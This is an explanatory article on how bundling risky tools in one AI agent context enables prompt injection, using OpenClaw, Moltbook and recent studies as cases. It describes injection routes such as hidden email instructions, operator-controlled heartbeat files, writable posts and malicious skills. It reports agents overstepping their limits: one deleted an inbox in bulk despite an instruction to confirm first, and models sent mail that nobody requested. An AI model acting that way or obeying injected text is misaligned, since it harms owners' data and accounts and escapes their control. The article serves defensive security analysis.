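# Capability bundling in AI agents and the separation of tools by risk

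## How an agent's tools come to influence one another

An AI agent is a language model that runs tools in a loop to reach a goal. Tools are functions the model can call, for example to read a social feed, send an email, or run commands in the computer's shell, a text interface for starting programs and reading, changing or deleting files. Many personal agents have all of these tools, along with access to the user's documents and messaging accounts, and work through long jobs with little supervision.

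Capability bundling means placing tools that differ widely in possible harm in one agent context. The context is the text the model sees when it chooses its next step: instructions, conversation, tool descriptions and tool results. An agent that reads strangers' posts and can also run shell commands is a bundled agent. An agent with forty tools that all look up timetables is not, because the term refers to the spread of possible harm, not the number of tools. Bundling worries security researchers because a stranger's post, once it is in the context, can influence what the agent does with the shell, even if no code connects the feed reader to the shell.

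### The loop

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, surveyed open-source personal agents and traced a typical run from start to finish. The agent waits for an event, which may be a message from the user, a signal from another web service or a timer. (A scheduled turn in which the agent checks its sources without a request from anyone is called a heartbeat.) A gateway checks whether the sender may talk to the agent. Then the runtime, the ordinary program that surrounds the model, assembles the context from instructions about the agent's identity, notes from its long-term memory, the chat so far, a description of each available tool and installed skill, and the event itself. A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with code, that extends what the agent can do.

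The model reads all this and returns some text. If the text includes a tool call, the runtime extracts the tool's name and arguments, runs the tool, and appends the call and its result to the context. The model then reads the whole context again and chooses what to do next. The cycle stops when the model signals that it has finished or when it reaches a fixed limit of steps. If M is the list of messages, each pass computes x = LLM(M), and if x calls a tool that returns r, the runtime replaces M with M + x + r. Each choice therefore depends on every earlier result still in the list.

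Pirch and colleagues use the example of a user who wants next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. On the first pass, the model has the request, the user's location from memory, and descriptions of a weather tool and a spreadsheet tool. It calls the weather tool, which returns the forecast as text. On the next pass, the model copies figures from that text into a spreadsheet call. What the spreadsheet tool writes therefore depends on what the weather service returned, even though the two aren't connected. The user wants this dependence, but it also means that a wrong figure in the forecast ends up in the spreadsheet, and that any sentence in the forecast addressed to the agent reaches the model.

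When a user chains several programs together in a conventional operating system, one program cannot read another's memory, and data passes between them only through explicit channels. In the four agents that Pirch and colleagues examined closely, by contrast, tools called one after another shared a single context, and the researchers found no deliberate attempt to separate them. The output of one tool could influence the next whether it was malicious or "just dysfunctional". Agents sometimes summarise a long context, but they do so to save space, not to separate the tools. Summarising can even make matters worse, because an error or a planted sentence that survives into the agent's memory will influence later sessions too.

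A tool can influence an agent without running, because its description is in the context from the start. If the tool comes from an outside provider, an outsider wrote that description. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that sample calls in a tool's description can bias an agent's later calls.

### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Prompt injection is text from an outsider that the model treats as an instruction. Anthropic gives an example in its September 2026 system card (a public report of a model's test results) for its model Claude Fable 5.1. An attacker sends an email with a hidden request to forward a month of internal messages. When the user asks the agent to summarise the inbox, the agent reads the hidden request and, if the attack works, forwards the messages as though the user had asked. The attacker can send the same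 email to a thousand inboxes, so they don't need to choose a victim.

Prompt injection takes its name from SQL injection, an older attack in which a website passes a visitor's input to its database and the database runs it as a command. Programmers largely solved that problem by sending the command and the input separately, so that the database can never interpret the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that this fix does not work for language models because they do not distinguish commands from data as a database does. They only predict what comes next in a run of text. Detectors, special training and labels around outside text all try to add this distinction to a technology that lacks it.

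Developers label the text a model reads to show which parts come from the user, which from a tool and which from the model's own earlier reasoning. Training is meant to make the model obey the user and treat tool output only as information. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether the model's internal activity reflects these labels. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different labels and trained a simple classifier on that activity to tell which label was present. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening, where its results depended almost entirely on the style of the text rather than the labels. It gave passages in the style of the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning when they were correctly labelled,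 83% when there were no labels, and 85% when the labels attributed everything to the user.

The same measure predicted which attacks would work. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the classifier found the least confusion about who was speaking, and 70% of the time when it found the most.

Even a model that could perfectly separate instructions from data would need a rule for handling the instructions it found in tool results, and ignoring them all is a bad rule. *RAISED* (2026), a study of how to train models against injection, describes a web page that asks the agent to enter a code sent to the user's inbox. An agent that ignores this request cannot finish its task. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) describe a harder case, an email that requests a travel refund and says the department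 head has approved it. The right response depends on whether that claim is true, which the agent cannot determine from the email alone. They argue informally that any fixed rule strict enough to block every false claim of this sort will also block some true ones. They also tested two of Meta's injection detectors, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, on thousands of emails that differed only in whether one clause claimed an authority the user had not granted. Both detectors did about as well as chance.

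*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that outside text can also do damage without containing any instructions, by corrupting the arguments of a tool call. For instance, a false address on a web page may end up in the "to" field of an email that the user asked the agent to send.

The measured success rate of attacks has fallen steeply, however. Gray Swan, a security firm, built a benchmark from 1,804 attacks that had worked well across models in public competitions. According to Anthropic, these attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 1.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The best model from any other developer had a rate of 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. The Decoder reported in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* that no attacks succeeded against an earlier Claude model across 129 browser scenarios,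 but also noted that OpenAI had conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

These gains are real, and an agent's owner should prefer a model that has them, but the rates apply to particular attacks. The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 at 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark; Anthropic's later card, which included 670 more attacks and nine more scenarios, reported 4.8% for the same model. Wording can have a far larger effect. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested whether agents give up a secret they have orders to protect. The older model GPT-4o leaked nothing under the standard attacks and leaked every time under the strongest rewordings of the same request. When Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian let an automated attacker adapt its approach to an email assistant, its success rate rose from under 1% to 96.7%. Even a rate of 0.1%, if it held for an email sent to a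 thousand inboxes, would mean about one success. So even with the best models, it still matters which tools an agent has available when it reads outside text.

### What one call can do and what it makes possible

The obvious way to rank tools is by the most harm a single call can directly do. A feed reader ranks low because a call can at worst return useless text. A shell ranks high because one command can erase a disk, and sending email ranks near it, since nobody can reliably unsend a message.

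The ranking is sound for each tool alone, but the feed reader also brings outside text into the context, and the effect of that text depends entirely on the agent's other tools. If the agent can only read and summarise, a successful injection produces a bad summary. With a shell in the same context, the same injection may do anything the shell can do, even though the feed reader's code and the worst direct effect of calling it haven't changed. David C describes the worst case as equivalent to giving the attacker direct access to the tools.

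Adding a tool that seems harmless can also make a dangerous one riskier. A shell is dangerous even when the context contains only the user's own words, because the model may make a mistake with it, but strangers have no way to reach it. Adding a feed reader gives them one, by bringing their text into the context. A developer who reviews each new tool separately, asking only what that tool could break, will approve the feed reader. David C recommends a rule from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. A bundled agent instead processes the stranger's text with the owner's privileges.

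### Counting the routes to a leak

Counting the possible routes to a data leak shows how fast the danger grows with the number of tools. *The Framing Gap* lists three ingredients of a leak: confidential information, outside text, and a way to act on the outside world. (Willison and Meta have each built a similar three-part danger test.) An agent with eight tools might have three that bring in outside text (a social feed, a web browser and an inbox), two that read private data (the user's files and the chat history), and three that act outward (by posting, sending mail or running shell commands). A route to a leak uses one tool from each group, for example the feed, then the files, then mail, so this agent has 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 routes.

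Suppose the user installs a second feed reader. This low-stakes tool can pair with either private reader and any of the three outward actions, so it adds 2 × 3 = 6 routes, for a total of 24. If the user instead keeps the original eight tools but moves the feed and the posting tool into a separate context, the main context has two sources, two private readers and two actions, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 routes. The separate context has no private data, so it adds none.

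| Arrangement | Outside text | Private data | Outward actions | Routes to a leak | Source–action pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight tools in one context | 3 | 2 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| The same, with a second feed reader | 4 | 2 | 3 | 24 | 12 |
| Feed and posting moved out: main context | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Feed and posting moved out: feed context | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Separating the contexts removes more than half the routes without taking any tools from the user. This reduction depends on the contexts staying separate. If the feed's context sends summaries back to the main context, those summaries still count as outside text, and the main context has 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 routes.

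The count is a rough measure because it weights all routes equally, even though some are more likely than others. Eight routes through a poorly defended surface could well be worse than eighteen through well-defended ones. In the Gray Swan results that Anthropic reports for Fable 5.1, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 4.1% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in ordinary tool use.

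The count of 18 routes also assumes that each tool has a single job. A real inbox holds both private data and outside text, so Anthropic's example of the forwarded messages needs only the inbox and the mail tool, and the count leaves it out. Counting the inbox as a private reader too brings the total to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. A shell belongs in all three groups if it can fetch web pages, read files and send data out, as it often can. Sometimes no private reader is needed because the secret is already in the context. *The Framing Gap* mentions access tokens and earlier private conversation as examples.

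The Gray Swan scenarios include harms other than leaks, such as destroyed data, compromised systems and payments the user never intended. For these, an attacker needs only a source of outside text and an action the agent can take. The last column of the table counts those pairs. Moving the feed and posting tools into their own context reduces the count from nine to five, a smaller improvement than the one for leaks. One of the remaining five is in that new context, where a stranger's post can still cause the agent to post something in the user's name.

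### Bundling without an attacker

One tool can disturb another without a malicious outsider. In *ISOLATEGPT*, Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024) describe a user who installs a fiction-writing app with instructions for the model to be imaginative and a symptom-checking app with instructions for it to be objective. Both sets of instructions are legitimate, but because both are in the context, the model may apply either to the wrong task. A travel app and the symptom checker may also both use the term "personal data" for different information, leading the model to give the travel app what the user disclosed about an illness.

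Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian measured something close to these plausible scenarios. They gave a model an email, a tool for sending email, and a user's request only to summarise what was pending. The system instructions allowed the model to send email only where appropriate, for instance where the user had authorised it. In the neutral half of the test, the emails made no false claim of authority, though some said that an automated reply would be fine. The model should not have replied to any of them, but Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, replied 49.8% of the time. A version with extra training against prompt injection replied 85.1% of the time, which suggests that resisting attacks and staying within the limits of a request are separate skills.

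Llama-3.3-70B is an old model by now, so its rate is weak evidence about the best current ones, but the problem is not limited to that model. In further experiments, the same researchers gave models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.4, single messages that mixed several requests. Permission for one request carried over to another in up to 65% of cases. A better model may make such mistakes less often. Under least privilege, an older principle in security engineering, a component gets only the access its task needs, so an agent that only has to write a summary gets no tool for sending mail. It then cannot send the unwanted reply, however badly it misreads the request.

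## OpenClaw and the reasons a personal agent holds every tool

Developers of personal agents usually set least privilege aside and give one agent every tool its owner might want. One example is OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent that first appeared in November 2025 as Clawdbot and was later renamed Moltbot, then OpenClaw. Owners run it on their own computer and talk to it through the chat apps they already use. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* reports that the project gained more than 85,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub in about a week. *OpenClaw*, from the guide Agentic AI, gives a total of 373,000 by May 2026. Stars are bookmarks, so these figures measure interest rather than use.

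### The parts of OpenClaw

The gateway is a program that runs continuously on the owner's machine and connects the agent to WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord, Signal, iMessage and other services. The gateway also holds the settings and login credentials, according to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*. After checking a message's sender, it picks a session, a stored conversation whose history goes into the context.

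OpenClaw's *Overview* lists built-in tools that can run shell commands, read and change files, search the web and posts on X, operate a browser, send messages, schedule jobs, and read or write to the agent's other sessions. Owners can extend the agent with plugins and skills. A plugin is code that adds new tools and runs inside the gateway. A skill adds only a file of instructions, for an agent that "already has the tools it needs" but has to learn a procedure. If someone edits that file during a conversation, the agent picks up the new version on its next turn, so OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* advises owners to treat skill folders as trusted code.

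Agentic AI describes the agent's memory as plain text files on the owner's machine, next to the conversations and skills. An agent with a shell on that machine can therefore read and rewrite its own memory.

The heartbeat wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default, or every hour for owners who sign in with an Anthropic account. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* explains that this scheduled turn runs in the agent's main session, which also holds the owner's conversation. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2025) already described this arrangement in December 2025.

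Under the standard heartbeat instruction, the agent should follow a checklist if one exists, leave old tasks alone, and stay silent if nothing needs attention. The developers' sample checklist begins with a quick check of the inboxes for anything urgent, so an owner who copies it brings strangers' mail into the main session twice an hour. The chat window hides the silent turns, but the stored transcript can keep them, so the mail may already be in the agent's context when the owner makes the next request. Posts from Moltbook, a social network for agents, can enter the context the same way and then pass into the agent's memory.

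### From a chat window to a shell

In March 2026, OpenClaw's developers tried to give new users fewer tools by default. Version 2026.3.2 set new local installations to the "messaging" profile, a named list of allowed tools that contained one tool for sending messages and four for working with sessions. In the release notes, the developers listed this as a breaking change and explained that new set-ups would no longer start with broad coding and system tools.

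An owner who installed that version and asked the agent to read a file found that it had no tool for doing so. CoClaw, an independent site about OpenClaw, had found two reports of this problem on GitHub by 6 March. In one, the owner complained that the agent had become a chat-only assistant. The remedy that came out of the discussion there was to change the profile from "messaging" to "coding".

That one-word change adds far more than the file-reading tool the owner wanted. OpenClaw's *Configuration* describes a later version of the settings, in which the messaging profile has five tools and the coding profile has 23, including the shell, three web tools and a scheduler.

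The coding profile leaves out the tool for sending messages to other conversations. An owner who wants it can add it by hand or choose the "full" profile, which has no restrictions. The owner might then connect email. One way is through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools from many providers to one AI application. According to OpenClaw's documentation, both the coding and the messaging profile allow any MCP tools the owner has configured, so the owner doesn't need to approve them a second time. Another way is a skill that handles mail from the command line, which needs the shell. Either way, an agent that could once only chat can now read mail from strangers while it has access to the owner's files and a shell. Each step had a sensible purpose, and the owner never had to review all the tools together.

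In response to the complaints, OpenClaw made "coding" the default profile for new local installations, while keeping any profile an owner had already chosen. The developers presented this as a compromise that restores file and shell tools without forcing the unrestricted profile on anyone.

### What OpenClaw separates by default

The developers are open about the limits of the design. In OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, they define one trust boundary per gateway, meaning that a gateway should serve a single person or a team whose members trust one another. Anyone who can message an agent can use all the tools it has. People who don't trust each other need separate gateways, ideally on separate computers. The developers also close reports of prompt injection without action unless the attack got past a permission check, a login or a sandbox. (A sandbox is a restricted environment that keeps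 a program away from the rest of the computer.)

The defaults below come from these pages, from OpenClaw's *Security* and from OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*.

| Control | Default | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Network access to the gateway | Same machine only, on an ordinary installation | Other computers cannot connect |
| Direct messages from unknown senders | Pairing code on most chat services | The agent does not process the message |
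| Group chats | Approved groups only | Other groups cannot use the agent |
| Tool profile for new local installations | Coding | The agent starts with files, web and shell |
| Approval before shell commands | Off | Commands run at once |
| Sandbox | Off | Tools run directly on the owner's computer |
| Separate session for the heartbeat | Off | Scheduled checks join the main conversation |
| Access to other sessions | All sessions on the gateway | An agent outside a sandbox can read other agents' transcripts |
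| Sending messages across chat services | On, for agents with the message tool | A request in one app can lead to a message in another |

The first three controls strictly limit who can talk to the agent, while the rest place loose limits on what it can do once it is running. Web pages and emails that the agent fetches itself never pass the sender check, so the strict controls don't apply to them. This division would be reasonable if outside text arrived only as messages from identifiable senders.

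The developers' principles go further than the defaults. They put identity first and scope second, and tell owners to "assume the model can be manipulated" and to limit the damage it could then do. The defaults leave approvals and the sandbox off, so limiting the damage falls mostly to the owner. In January 2026 the developers called running an agent with a shell "spicy" and warned in OpenClaw's *Security* (2026) that no set-up was perfectly secure. The current page describes owners who keep the defaults as "in good shape". That is a fair assessment of the risk from uninvited senders and network intruders, but it is hard to defend for an agent that reads the open web and runs shell commands without asking.

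OpenClaw supports different tool limits for different agents, but the owner has to write them. In one sample configuration, the main agent runs on the owner's computer with full tool access, while a family agent runs in a sandbox and can only read files and reply in the current conversation. Another sample gives a public agent messaging and session tools but no access to files or the shell. freeCodeCamp's tutorial *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* suggests a similar split between an agent for private messages and one for a team's support channel.

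All these arrangements divide agents by who is talking to them. They do not divide the owner's agent by the risk of its tools or the origin of what it reads, though that agent is the most likely to have both mail and shell access. The division is also incomplete, because the owner's unsandboxed agent can read the public agent's transcripts by default. Unless the owner narrows that access, a stranger's message to the public agent can still reach the context of the agent with shell access.

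With the sandbox turned on, a bad command can do much less, because by default the sandbox has no network connection and no access to the agent's usual workspace. But the model still reads everything in one context, and the gateway, with its messaging accounts, stays outside the sandbox. One mode sandboxes every session except the main one, which protects the owner from group chats but not from a web page opened in the owner's own conversation.

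### Why the tools end up together

The simplest explanation is that useful tasks involve several tools. To send a signed lease to the landlord, an agent has to find a file and attach it to an email. If one agent has the files and another has the mail, something must carry the lease between them. The events of March 2026 support this explanation. CoClaw reports that users saw the smaller tool set as a failure of the product's core promise. Two complaints are weak evidence of what most owners want, but the developers' reversal is stronger evidence, since they gave up a safer default that they had just introduced. Still, the episode shows only that owners wanted files and a shell. Nobody offered them the choice of keeping those tools in a separate context from strangers' text, so it doesn't show that they wanted the two together.

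A second attraction is continuity. Palo Alto Networks considers persistent memory the key to OpenClaw, because an agent that remembers a conversation from months ago can act as a real assistant. This is a security company's opinion rather than a survey of owners, but OpenClaw's design is consistent with it. According to *Session Management*, a page in OpenSkyNet's copy of the OpenClaw documentation, all direct messages share the main session "for continuity". The installer has since moved to a narrower setting that separates direct messages by app and sender.

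The heartbeat is better evidence because continuity costs money there. In March 2026, Zhang (2026, *Heartbeat*) added an option to run each heartbeat in a fresh session. This cuts a run from about 100,000 tokens (the units in which models read text and providers charge for it) to between 2,000 and 5,000. At 48 heartbeats a day, the total falls from 4.8 million tokens to at most 240,000. The option is still off by default. Turning it on would save owners money and keep the results of scheduled checks out of their main conversation, so cost cannot explain the default. The wish for an assistant that knows what its owner has been discussing probably does, but this is an inference, and inertia could also explain it because the shared session came first. The option clears only the history, and the owner's tool policy still determines whether a heartbeat can run commands.

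This also weakens a common argument that separate contexts are too expensive. Separation can use far fewer tokens, at least for a short routine check that doesn't need the conversation. A task that spans two contexts may add overhead, which researchers have measured in experimental systems such as IsolateGPT. For an OpenClaw owner, the bigger burden is time and trouble. The owner must build a software image before using the standard sandbox. The default image lacks Node, a program that some skills need, and installing it later fails because the sandbox has no network. The sandbox doesn't inherit the access keys that skills use, so the owner must supply them again. One of the remote versions copies files in before every command and back out afterwards. A system administrator could handle all this without difficulty, but a person who wanted help with email may well give up at the first error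 message.

An agent can also gain tools one at a time, sometimes without any action by the owner. When OpenClaw's developers allowed agents to send messages across chat services by default, existing installations adopted the change when they upgraded, unless the owner had explicitly refused it. An earlier version of the settings in OpenClaw's documentation limited an agent to its current session and any sessions it had started, but the present default gives it access to every session on the gateway. The coding profile also seems to have grown. OpenSkyNet's copy of the tool list, apparently an older one, gives that profile files, a shell, sessions, memory and an image tool, and the later list adds web search and page fetching. If an owner had chosen "coding" to work on local files, that addition would let an agent with shell access read text from the web.

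Nobody seems to review the resulting set of tools, though this is an inference from this history. OpenClaw has an audit command, and a careful owner will run it. But the developers describe it as a way to check whether an installation has drifted from the defaults, and the defaults already let the same agent read web pages and run shell commands.

The shell is especially important in this accumulation of tools because so many small jobs can run through it. For example, a skill might teach an agent to post on a social network. The skill is only text, so an agent without a dedicated posting tool may have to send the post with a shell command. The owner then cannot remove the shell without losing the ability to post. OpenClaw's definition of a skill allows this, and the sandbox instructions about Node and access keys indicate that some skills do run programs. These documents do not show how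 many skills could work without a shell.

In February 2026, Willison (2026) republished an owner's account of an OpenClaw agent that deleted much of an inbox. The owner had told it to "confirm before acting", could not stop it from a phone, and had to run to the computer. The accompanying screenshot shows the agent deleting mail in bulk with terminal commands, so it seems to have reached the mail through the shell, where one command can delete a thousand messages. The instruction to confirm was only text in the context, which the model could fail to follow. OpenClaw can make the gateway wait for approval regardless of what the model does, but this setting is off by default.

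Another cause is that online services typically issue a credential for the owner's whole account, even if the agent only needs to send one message. Some services offer read-only access, but even that usually covers the whole mailbox. The gateway keeps the credentials for every connected service for later tasks. Cloud Security Alliance's *OpenClaw Threat Model MAESTRO Framework Analysis* adds that OpenClaw stored them in unencrypted files, so an attacker who could read the disk could take over all the connected accounts. An agent with an unrestricted shell can read the disk too, so the bundle may be wider than the tool list suggests, because a shell command can use an account for which the agent has no tool.

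OpenClaw's developers can use narrower credentials where they control both ends of the connection. When OpenClaw sends coding work to a rented cloud machine, it creates a job-specific credential that expires after ten minutes, and the machine holds no lasting credential for the model or GitHub. The developers cannot impose the same scheme on an outside mail provider. They could put a checking program between the agent and the mailbox, but this would require more set-up.

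### Dots and Muse

OpenClaw's owners at least have to install it and choose which services to connect. By autumn 2026 the largest AI companies were selling personal agents to people who would never open a configuration file. OpenAI launched its Dots agents in September for its more expensive subscriptions, and on 2 December opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. Fortune (December 2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...*, reports that Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects, and can start doing so without being asked.

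Even this short list has the features that make bundling risky. An agent that can read web pages and incoming mail, and can send mail and buy things, has four possible pairs of an outside source and an action. Two of them end in a payment, which is harder to reverse than a bad summary. An agent that acts unprompted, as OpenClaw does on a heartbeat, may also act when its owner isn't watching. The list shows that OpenAI expects ordinary subscribers to want the combination of tools that OpenClaw's owners assembled for themselves. But a company can offer all these functions and keep them in separate contexts, so Dots may not be a bundled agent in the strict sense.

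Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, Meta's competing agent, within a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, October 2026).

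## Moltbook, where agents with shell access read and post

Much of what researchers know about how OpenClaw agents behave among strangers comes from Moltbook, a Reddit-style discussion site that Matt Schlicht launched on 28 January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote there in communities called submolts, while people are supposed only to watch. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) reports that the site had a claimed 1.5 million agents within 72 hours. Reading a feed like this carries little risk by itself, but many of the agents that read it could also run shell commands.

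### How an agent joined

The owner sent the agent a link to a file on the site and asked it to follow the instructions there. Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, described the file two days after the launch. It was a skill that had the agent run shell commands to copy the site's instruction files into its skills folder, and it gave further commands for registering an account and for reading and writing posts. The security company Tenable tried the process and reported in *I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook* that an agent needed only these files and a standard command-line program for web requests. Moltbook therefore supplied no separate tool for reading the feed that an owner could allow while keeping the shell switched off.

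The skill also told the agent to add an entry to its heartbeat checklist. Whenever four hours had passed since the last visit, the agent was to fetch a second file from Moltbook's server and follow its instructions, which were to check the feed and optionally comment or post.

An owner could read the second file on the day of joining, but the agent would follow whatever version it fetched on its next visit. Training against prompt injection offers little protection here, because the user's own checklist included an instruction to obey the fetched text.

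### What the site's operator could do

Willison immediately saw the risk, and hoped that the site's owner would never abuse the arrangement and that the site would never be hacked. *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw*, an analysis by the AI security company Irregular, calls the feed an "unauthenticated control plane", meaning a channel that can direct many machines without proof of who is giving the orders. It adds that the maintainer, or anyone who took over the maintainer's account, could push a change to all the connected agents at once.

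The operator could only write instructions, which the model might refuse, and an agent could use only the tools its owner had allowed. But if an agent had an unrestricted shell and needed no approval to run commands, only the model's judgement limited what the instructions in the operator's file could lead it to do on the owner's computer.

Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, recovered 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files from between 30 January and 5 March, identified six changes, and compared activity on the site before and after each one. On 5 February Moltbook cut the instructed interval between visits from four hours to 30 minutes, so an agent that complied went from six visits a day to 48. Its owner paid for the extra reading without having to approve it. Around 1 March Moltbook rewrote a file to tell agents not to post merely because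 time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48%.

The researchers conclude that agents' behaviour follows from these files. This is probably broadly right, but the individual effects are less clear than they look. Daily posts had more than doubled in the week before the March rewrite, so part of the fall may be the end of a surge. After an instruction of 14 February against promoting cryptocurrency in the main submolt, such posts fell by 83%, but their share of posts there fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, because posting of every kind had dropped. Weidener and colleagues also cite an early study that found no reliable four-hour rhythm in the posts. Some agents may have ignored the schedule, and some of the supposed agents were people.

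### The exposed database

People other than Moltbook's operator could also control what agents read there. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes how the cloud security company's researchers browsed the site as ordinary visitors on 31 January and, within minutes, found a database key in the code that the site sends to every browser. Such a key is harmless if the database has rules about who may see which rows. Moltbook's database had no such rules, so anyone with the key could read and write everything in it.

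The database held login tokens for 1.5 million agents, and an outsider could have used any agent's token to post as that agent. It also held about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some of the conversations included working credentials for other services, such as OpenAI keys in plain text. Schlicht had said publicly that AI wrote all the site's code.

Write access was the more serious problem for the agents' owners. Wiz's researchers confirmed they had it by changing the text of a live post. Anyone else who found the key could have rewritten a popular post that thousands of agents were about to read. Wiz did not show that an outsider could change the instruction file, and its account mentions no malicious use of the access. Moltbook's team closed the last gap at 01:00 UTC on 1 February, just over three hours after Wiz first made contact. Another researcher,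 Jameson O'Reilly, had found the same fault independently.

The records also showed that only about 17,000 people were behind the site's 1.5 million agents, because a simple program could register accounts without limit. A person could also post as an agent with one web request.

### What the posts contained

Anyone could open an account and post, so an attacker could put text in front of agents without access to the database. In *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026), from the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, Riegler and Gautam counted 506 injection attempts in 19,802 posts from the first days, or 2.6%. A single account wrote 60 of them, nearly all identical. The example in the report asks agents to upvote the post and follow an account, which is closer to spam than to sabotage.

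In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) used a much looser measure. They listed words that direct a reader to do something, such as "run", "use", "should" and "how to", and divided the number of matches in each post by its length. Any score above zero made a post "action-inducing", and 7,173 of 39,026 posts (18.4%) qualified. The figure measures how often accounts gave advice, including harmless advice such as how to water a cactus, so it doesn't show how much of the advice was dangerous. Replies that warned against a post were more common when the post gave directions, but the researchers also identified warnings by keywords.

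The security firm 10a Labs (2026), in *When Agents Talk*, used a language model to sort 228,684 posts from the first seventeen days, and classed 18.28% as harmful. This figure is close to Manik and Wang's only by coincidence. Most of these posts were insults or pushy rhetoric, and 10a Labs concedes that its "manipulative" category may catch too much. Only 3,378 posts, or 1.48%, were classed as malicious, a label that a security specialist then checked by hand. They included requests for access keys, invitations to install unvetted skills, offers to route an agent's model traffic through a stranger's server, and commands with a hidden purpose. These posts often appeared in ordinary discussions of how to run an agent, so an owner could not avoid them by limiting the agent to submolts that seemed sensible.

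Zerhoudi and colleagues studied 40 days of posts and comments and classified 7.2% as malicious. Because they included comments and labelled content by its similarity to hand-sorted examples, the difference from 10a Labs' figure may reflect the method as much as any decline of the site. Ten accounts produced 20.5% of the content in the toxic, manipulative and malicious categories. 10a Labs traced 7,179 spam posts on 31 January, which peaked at about 5,000 in a minute, to two accounts that one person probably controlled. One of these accounts was also behind the 60 injections that Riegler and Gautam reported.

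In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) searched 137,485 posts and their comments for seven kinds of attack. Prompt injection in the narrow sense made up 3.7% of what they found, and social engineering, which works by persuasion, made up 31.9%. Most of the rest were ready-made web commands for agents to copy. They consider persuasion the most effective kind of attack because persuasive posts had the highest scores on the site. Those scores are poor evidence, because one such post had 730,718 upvotes in a period when the researchers counted 27,269 agents.

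The posts are also weak evidence of what agents write when left alone. Riegler stated in Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale* that the worst manipulators had instructions to behave as they did. Li (2026) concluded in *The Moltbook Illusion*, based on the timing of accounts' posts, that the famous posts about machine consciousness and hostility to humanity were "overwhelmingly human-driven". A post poses the same security risk to an agent that reads it whether a person or a program wrote it.

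### Whether agents obeyed

Counts of posts cannot show whether any agent followed the instructions in a post. Manik and Wang acknowledge that they had no information about whether agents carried out instructions, and 10a Labs did not try to measure this. Zhang, Mei and colleagues found that 4.9% of replies to attacks were compliant, 7.5% were defensive, and 17.0% treated the attack as a philosophical topic, but even a compliant reply does not show that the agent acted on the attack.

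The best evidence that agents acted on posts comes from a live test in which researchers at the security company Zenity Labs posted links to a website they controlled and recorded the visits. *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* reports visits from more than 1,000 separate agent endpoints in over 70 countries within a week. The Decoder adds that posts written as narratives worked and crude injections did not. If the visitors were agents, as Zenity Labs concludes, a stranger's post was enough to make many of them contact an unknown server. However, opening a link is fairly normal for an agent reading a feed, and the researchers deliberately asked for nothing worse, so the test does not show how many of these agents would have run a destructive command.

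A Tenable researcher joined the site posing as an agent, tried to get other accounts to run a command, and reported "minimal success". Some agents disclosed their owners' first names and hobbies. The researcher saw no sign that attackers were taking over agents in large numbers.

None of these researchers documents a case in which a malicious Moltbook post led an agent to damage its owner's computer or accounts. The harm on record had other sources, including the database, which exposed credentials that agents had shared in private, and ClawHub, the public registry for OpenClaw skills. Fortune (2026) reported that the group OpenSourceMalware had found 14 fake skills on ClawHub, uploaded within days, which posed as cryptocurrency tools and infected computers. The registry and the feed were connected, however. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 48.4% of all links on Moltbook led to ClawHub,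 and Tenable mentions malware in skill collections that Moltbook posts advertised.

The lack of a documented case is only mildly reassuring, because the researchers could see the posts but not the owners' machines. An owner who lost an access key might never connect the loss to something the agent had read.

### Misleading an agent without an injection

A post can also affect an agent that never follows strangers' instructions, if the agent believes what the post says. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested this in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026). They built a private replica of Moltbook from the site's published code and reset it between runs. The replica let them control the feed without misleading anyone's real agent.

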